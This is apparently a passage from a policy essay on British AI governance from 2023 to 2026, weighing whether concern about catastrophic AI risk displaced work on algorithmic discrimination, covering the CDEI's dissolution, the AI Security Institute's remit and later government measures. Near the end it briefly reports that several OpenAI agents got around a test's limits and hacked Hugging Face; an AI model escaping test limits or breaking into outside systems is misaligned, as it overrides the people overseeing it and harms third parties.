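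The American case also helps test the donor explanation. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* reports that the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, had taken $25 million from Open Philanthropy and heavily shaped the executive order. If so, effective altruists were funding policy work in both capitals. That funding might help explain why both governments set up institutes to test AI, but not why the British one had ten times the budget.

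Each government mostly used the means it already had. The EU amended its bill, the American president used executive powers, and Britain, which had no AI bill to amend, turned a taskforce with £100 million into a testing institute. Three cases are too few to isolate one cause, because these governments also differ in their constitutions, their economies and their relations with AI companies. But advances in AI and warnings about it probably prompted all three to act, with domestic politics and existing institutions determining what kind of action each took.

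## Did attention to catastrophe displace attention to discrimination?

As ministers took up catastrophic risk in 2023, some British researchers and campaigners complained that the government was neglecting harms AI was already causing. In June Mhairi Aitken, an ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, wrote in *New Scientist* that claims about extinction were frightening mainly because they were "significantly reshaping and redirecting conversations" about AI. *Nature* said in an editorial the same month that people should stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks.

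The worry predated ChatGPT. Toby Walsh and John Naughton had raised it with the Lords committee that reported in 2018. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a 2022 interview study, one academic said that stories about AGI are easy to tell, but that this doesn't make AGI the greatest risk. By autumn 2023, critics could also point to things the government had done.

### Complaints before the Bletchley summit

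Dame Wendy Hall, co-author of the government's 2017 review of AI, told the Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 17 October 2023 that she could not tell whether Britain still had a functioning AI strategy. Ministers had disbanded the AI Council, on which she had sat, in May or June. She said they had also "quietly let go" the board of the CDEI in August, although Computer Weekly's *Experts call for government to look beyond AI safety* gives the date as September. She had heard that the Office for AI was now working mostly on the summit.

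Hall dated the change to a "March pivot", around the time of the open letter calling for a pause. When a peer asked about the remote possibility that AI would massacre the human race, she said it would not, at least in the lifetimes of those present. She thought it more important to regulate facial recognition, a mature technology for which Britain still had no specific rules three years after Edward Bridges won his appeal.

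Many of the losses Hall feared were economic. She talked about training, schools and Britain's fall from third to fourth in an international ranking of AI readiness. Jeremy Silver, who ran Digital Catapult, an organisation that helps companies adopt new technology, said officials who had worked with it on other subjects had been diverted to the summit. His testimony is direct evidence that the summit took up officials' time, but the work they put aside was mainly about business, and neither witness said that anyone had stopped working on discrimination.

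The campaigners' complaint dealt more directly with discrimination. On 30 October more than 100 organisations and individuals, including the Trades Union Congress, Liberty and Amnesty International, sent Rishi Sunak an open letter, quoted at length in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023). The signatories called the summit a closed event, "overly focused on speculation" about remote existential risks, and complained that the companies building frontier AI were helping to write the rules for it. They gave examples of present harm, such as an algorithm firing someone or a lender profiling an applicant by identity or postcode. They did not dismiss future dangers, and argued that tackling present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks".

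One academic quoted in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes* said the organisers had defined safety so narrowly that a decade of research on the ethics and regulation of AI was "effectively being ignored". Academics writing for the Edinburgh Futures Institute argued that nobody had ever made a dangerous technology safer by drawing on a narrower range of expertise.

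### The government's reply

The summit's organisers had said from the start that they did not mean to play down bias or misinformation, but thought that existing international bodies and national policies could deal with them better. This makes some sense, because a biased recruitment program in Leeds is a matter for British law, whereas a model that helps terrorists make a virus could endanger every country.

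Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, went further when he appeared before the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 8 November. He said one of the discussions at Bletchley had covered bias and discrimination. When Greg Clark, the chair, asked whether these were "dimensions of safety", Clifford replied that the organisers very much saw them that way.

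He also described a demonstration that the new AI Safety Institute had given at the summit. Researchers asked a model for advice and varied the clues about the person's social class. The model gave less ambitious advice when the clues suggested that the person was working class. The researchers used the same method as Joe Collier at St George's. The result shows how bias can fall outside discrimination law, because class is not a protected characteristic under the Equality Act.

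But Clifford also told the MPs that one of the big questions the summit had left open was whether bias should count as a safety issue, and that governments held a broad range of views on it. Emran Mian, a senior civil servant at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, thought that press reports had "massively oversold" the split between people worried about present harms and people worried about extinction. He pointed out that civil society organisations had attended the summit and that AI companies also worked on bias.

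In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (4 September 2026), its chair, Chi Onwurah, objected that Clifford had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while intending to remain chair of ARIA, the public research funder, and called this a clear conflict of interest. Her objection gives critics of the companies' influence a new argument, but it does not show that Clifford's evidence in 2023 was wrong.

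Huw Price, a philosopher and co-founder of CSER, answered the *Nature* editorial in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). He asked why people should not care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. He thought those who dismissed catastrophe had overlooked the ordinary principle of risk management that a very large possible loss deserves attention even if it is unlikely. This is a good answer to anyone who says catastrophic risk deserves no attention, but most signatories of the October letter were complaining about how officials had divided their time and invitations.

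Attention to catastrophe displaced attention to discrimination only if work on discrimination shrank, or grew less than it otherwise would have, and concern about catastrophe was a cause. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, questions the causal claim critics often make, that talk of extinction created hype and investment, which drew attention away from present harms. ChatGPT may instead have caused the investment, which may then have made more people worry about extinction.

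### An experiment with headlines

The best evidence on public opinion comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments by two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They recruited 10,800 people between February and June 2024. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about existential threats from AI. Another group read about immediate harms such as bias, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated different risks.

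If reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms, those who had just done so should have rated these harms lower than the control group did. The table shows the differences between the two groups. The *adjusted P-value* is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually want it to be below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and if all 69 had been false, about three would have fallen below that threshold by chance without the correction.

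| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Difference | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| The same | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| The same | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| The same | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
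| Impact of immediate harm, if it occurs | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| The same | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI more capable of existential harm, and in the first study they also made people think it more capable of immediate harm. The only sign of distraction was in the second study, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third study. Participants in the third study rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

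This is fairly strong evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people care less about bias. It is weaker evidence about Britain, because only 1,500 of the participants were British, all in the second study. The third study recruited only Americans, so it could not show whether the drop of 0.42 points would have recurred among British readers.

The experiments also did not require participants to choose between the two concerns. A participant can give high ratings to both extinction and bias, but an official has limited time, and working on one leaves less for the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, concludes that the findings count against a simple theory of individual distraction but leave open what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

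Warnings about extinction may not hold the public's attention well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rose when the messages were about nearer harms, such as losing a job or damage to mental health. They wrote that campaigns about existential risk had not produced sustained mobilisation. If so, the public was never so absorbed by extinction that it had no attention left for other harms.

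### What became of the CDEI

Critics have a better case when they point to the history of the government's organisations. The CDEI had led official work on algorithmic bias since 2018. It lost its advisory board in 2023, was renamed in 2024 and stopped being a separate body in 2025, while the AI Safety Institute grew.

In February 2024, on the day it responded to the white paper consultation, the government renamed the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, dropping the word "ethics". The UK government's *The CDEI is now the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* said the new name better reflected the unit's mission of helping organisations adopt AI responsibly. UKAuthority reported that the Office for AI also lost its separate identity, because AI had become central to the whole department's work.

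The unit closed the following January. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025) set out where its staff were going:

- Those working on responsible use of AI in the public sector, including openness about algorithms, joined the Government Digital Service.
- Those helping companies to check their AI systems joined a new AI Opportunities Unit.
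- Those studying public attitudes joined a team on digital inclusion.

Officials said this would put specialists closer to the people introducing AI. This is reasonable, since a fairness expert who works with the designers of a benefits system can catch a problem before it reaches the public. But an expert inside a team with a deadline may find it harder to object, and outsiders can no longer see the work.

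When asked in Parliament in October 2025 how many people were still doing the work of the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, the minister Ian Murray gave no current figure. He said the unit had employed about 32.9 full-time staff at the end of the 2023–24 financial year, and that there was "no direct equivalence" between its functions and those of the Government Digital Service (Parallel Parliament, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit: Staff*, 2025). The day before, he had named that service as one of the places where the unit's key areas now sat (Parallel Parliament, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*, 2025). The two answers therefore do not show how much of the unit's work survived.

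Mian told MPs in November 2023 that the AI Safety Institute had £100 million for that financial year and the next, and that ministers would keep funding it at that level until the end of the decade. Even if each of the 33 people in the successor to the CDEI cost £100,000 a year, a generous assumption, the unit's staff would have cost £3.3 million a year, about a fifteenth of the institute's £50 million.

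But the pursuit of economic growth explains what happened to the CDEI better than the fear of extinction does. The institute's budget came from the taskforce that ministers had created in 2023 to build British AI models, not from the CDEI, so the spending it most clearly replaced was on national capability. Ministers moved the CDEI's staff to teams responsible for spreading the use of AI in government and business, rather than to work on catastrophe. Even before the CDEI opened, Matt Hancock had wanted it to promote the technology's benefits.

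### Bias leaves the institute's remit

The AI Safety Institute's remit included bias when it opened. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, listed four subjects for the institute's early tests: misuse, effects on society, the security of the systems themselves, and loss of control. The effects on society included biased outputs and systemic discrimination, and officials expected tests of these effects to build on the CDEI's work. The institute might also develop tools to check training data for bias. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* described risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to people losing control of AI completely.

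Peter Kyle, the Labour technology secretary, narrowed the AI Safety Institute's remit on 14 February 2025, when he told the Munich Security Conference that he was renaming it the AI Security Institute. He said its staff were "not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination" or looking into freedom of speech. They were studying chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and the ways AI might undermine human control. Kyle also said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that losing control of advanced AI, especially AGI, "would be catastrophic". The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on subjects such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

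Kyle's wording blurs the distinction between measuring whether a model gives working-class people less ambitious advice, which is a scientific task, and deciding whether the difference is unacceptable, which is a political or legal one. He was right that scientists at a testing institute should not make that decision, but this is no reason to stop them from measuring the difference. The institute can likewise report how much a model helps someone plan a biological attack without deciding what the law on weapons should be.

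Ministers also gave conflicting accounts of how much had changed. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, stated that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In the same document, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. If they were right, the institute had never done much of the work on discrimination that ministers promised in 2023, although the demonstration at Bletchley shows that it did some.

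The renaming is the strongest evidence for displacement, since ministers explicitly dropped bias from the body's remit while loss of control remained in it. Even so, fear of extinction was probably not the main reason. Most of the dangers Kyle described were crimes and attacks that people could already attempt with AI's help. He also mentioned bias together with free speech, over which Donald Trump's new administration was attacking European governments. Three days earlier, Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI at a summit in Paris. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) calls the change in British policy a sharp turn.

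Politicians could also turn towards security while doubting that AI threatened human survival. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* says a House of Lords report had called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The immediate security risks it mentions are cyber-attacks, child sexual exploitation, terrorist material and disinformation. A politician who followed that advice could have arrived at a programme much like Kyle's.

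Scientists advising governments did not divide the risks in this way. Opinio Juris notes that the International AI Safety Report, written by 100 experts under Yoshua Bengio with support from Kyle's department, classes both bias and loss of control as malfunctions. In both cases, a system does something its makers did not intend.

### Automated decisions and the law

Legal protection against discriminatory algorithms became weaker in one important respect and stronger in another. Article 22 of the GDPR had generally barred significant decisions made by computer alone. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which became law that June, allows organisations to make most such decisions automatically if they tell the person, let them comment on and contest the decision, and provide a human review if asked.

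This puts more of the burden on the people affected. Suppose a program wrongly rejects 1,000 people and one in 50 asks for a review. A human reviews those 20 cases, and the other 980 rejections stand.

Parliament kept the stricter rule for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as a person's race, religion or health. This category does not include sex or age. The stricter rule would probably also not apply to a college that judged applicants by postcode and never recorded their ethnicity, even though its results might differ by race almost as much as if it had used ethnicity directly.

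The stronger protection narrows the loophole left by the word "solely" in Article 22. Under the 2025 Act, a decision counts as automated unless a human was meaningfully involved. The safeguards should therefore cover more cases in which staff approve a score without scrutiny, though courts and regulators will have to decide how much involvement is meaningful.

The timing of this change counts against the idea that fear of catastrophe caused it. Boris Johnson's government had put a very similar proposal before Parliament on 18 July 2022, four months before ChatGPT came out. On the same day it published the policy paper in which it told regulators to ignore "hypothetical" risks from AI. The bill failed to pass before the 2024 election, and Labour revived the proposal. Ministers in both parties wanted to reduce the burden on business, and those who started the process were among the least interested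 in superintelligence.

The Equality Act still applies, including the duty that South Wales Police had breached. In February 2024 ministers also said that central government departments would have to publish records of the algorithms they use. This requirement, set by policy rather than statute, met part of the CDEI's most demanding recommendation.

The companies building frontier AI acquired no binding duties under British law to prevent a catastrophe. Work on catastrophic risk received money, staff and the attention of prime ministers, but no legislation on it replaced the laws against discrimination.

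### Two inquiries and a new government

Parliament continued to discuss both discrimination and catastrophic risk. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a select committee of MPs and peers, began an inquiry into AI in July 2025 that covered privacy, discrimination and remedies for people whose rights an AI system had infringed. In January 2026 the House of Lords debated superintelligence, a subject that a Lords committee had set aside eight years earlier.

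The *Financial Times*, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, described AI as seeming "largely peripheral" for Andy Burnham when he became prime minister in July 2026. Burnham later admitted that others had to persuade him to appoint an AI minister to the cabinet, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*.

He nevertheless moved the AI Security Institute closer to the centre of government. That July, *DSIT's demise need not be a disaster* (Hillman, 2026) reported that the government was abolishing the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The institute went to the Cabinet Office, along with AI strategy and the use of AI in public services, while digital inclusion went to the culture department (Institute of Directors, *After DSIT where does UK tech policy go from here*). The people who had once worked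 together at the CDEI were now probably spread across more than one department.

The same month, several of OpenAI's agents got around the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In her September letter, Onwurah asked Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, whether companies had to report such incidents and whether their voluntary commitments were still enough. The critics of 2023 had called loss of control remote and speculative. The incident fell far short of human extinction, but by the autumn of 2026 ministers were responding to events that had already happened.

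### The October measures

In October Narayan said that a major cyber-attack on Britain was "likely, if not inevitable" and that the government would legislate wherever necessary. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* describes his plans to expand two trials in which frontier AI had helped find and fix more than 1,000 weaknesses in official computer systems, and to look at how organisations might report serious AI incidents and near misses. A policy professional's 2019 draft had proposed a similar reporting system.

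Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, said the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". Even incident reporting might apply only to the operators of essential services, such as a hospital whose systems an AI agent had broken into, and not to the company that made the agent.

On 24 October the government said it would give the AI Security Institute another £120 million and spend £100 million on a national laboratory that would use AI to detect biological threats, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The £120 million was more than the institute's budget for its first two years. None of the measures in the article concerned discrimination.

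In 2023 the institute expected to build on the work of several organisations on AI's social effects, including Polo's. In 2026 Polo objected that the government was doing too little to control the most powerful systems. People who care about fairness and people who fear catastrophe may therefore want some of the same things from Parliament, such as a legal duty on developers to report what goes wrong.

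### Burnham's tipping point

On Friday 27 November hackers attacked the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions. Two days later the AI Security Institute sent Burnham a letter, and he had the institute publish it. The institute's leaders wrote that companies were now using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. *Burnham* (Self, 2026) also quotes their warning that "there is no reliable evidence" that present safety techniques will be good enough for much more capable systems.

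On 30 November, Burnham read parts of the letter aloud to the Liaison Committee, a group of MPs who chair select committees. He told them the speed and nature of the attack showed that the hackers had used AI. Vanguard's *World at AI 'tipping point', UK PM warns* (2026) reports him as saying that AI could tip into "a technology that creates significant harm", though it could also be a major force for good. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and said he would put AI safety at the top of the agenda when Britain took over the G20 presidency in 2027.

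He hopes that other governments will sign a "Manchester Compact" based on four principles, which ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* sets out:

- AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Governments and the public should learn about the risks, and developers should report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing those risks.
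- AI should be a force for good, and bad actors should not be able to get hold of it.

The principles do not mention fairness or discrimination, although the Bletchley Declaration mentioned fairness and the reduction of bias. A government could still apply some of the principles to bias. A benefits program that wrongly picks out disabled claimants is going wrong in the ordinary sense, and independent experts could check for that error.

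The department the hackers attacked had already found signs of bias in one of its own programs. In December 2024 The Guardian reported that officials had assessed a machine-learning program used to look for fraud in claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. They found that it selected people of some ages and nationalities for investigation more often than others, and that there were also disparities by disability and marital status. The department replied that staff always made the final decision. After the cyber-attack, the prime minister ordered an urgent investigation and a review of cyber defences across Whitehall. The assessment of the fraud program had become public only because campaigners obtained it under freedom of information law.
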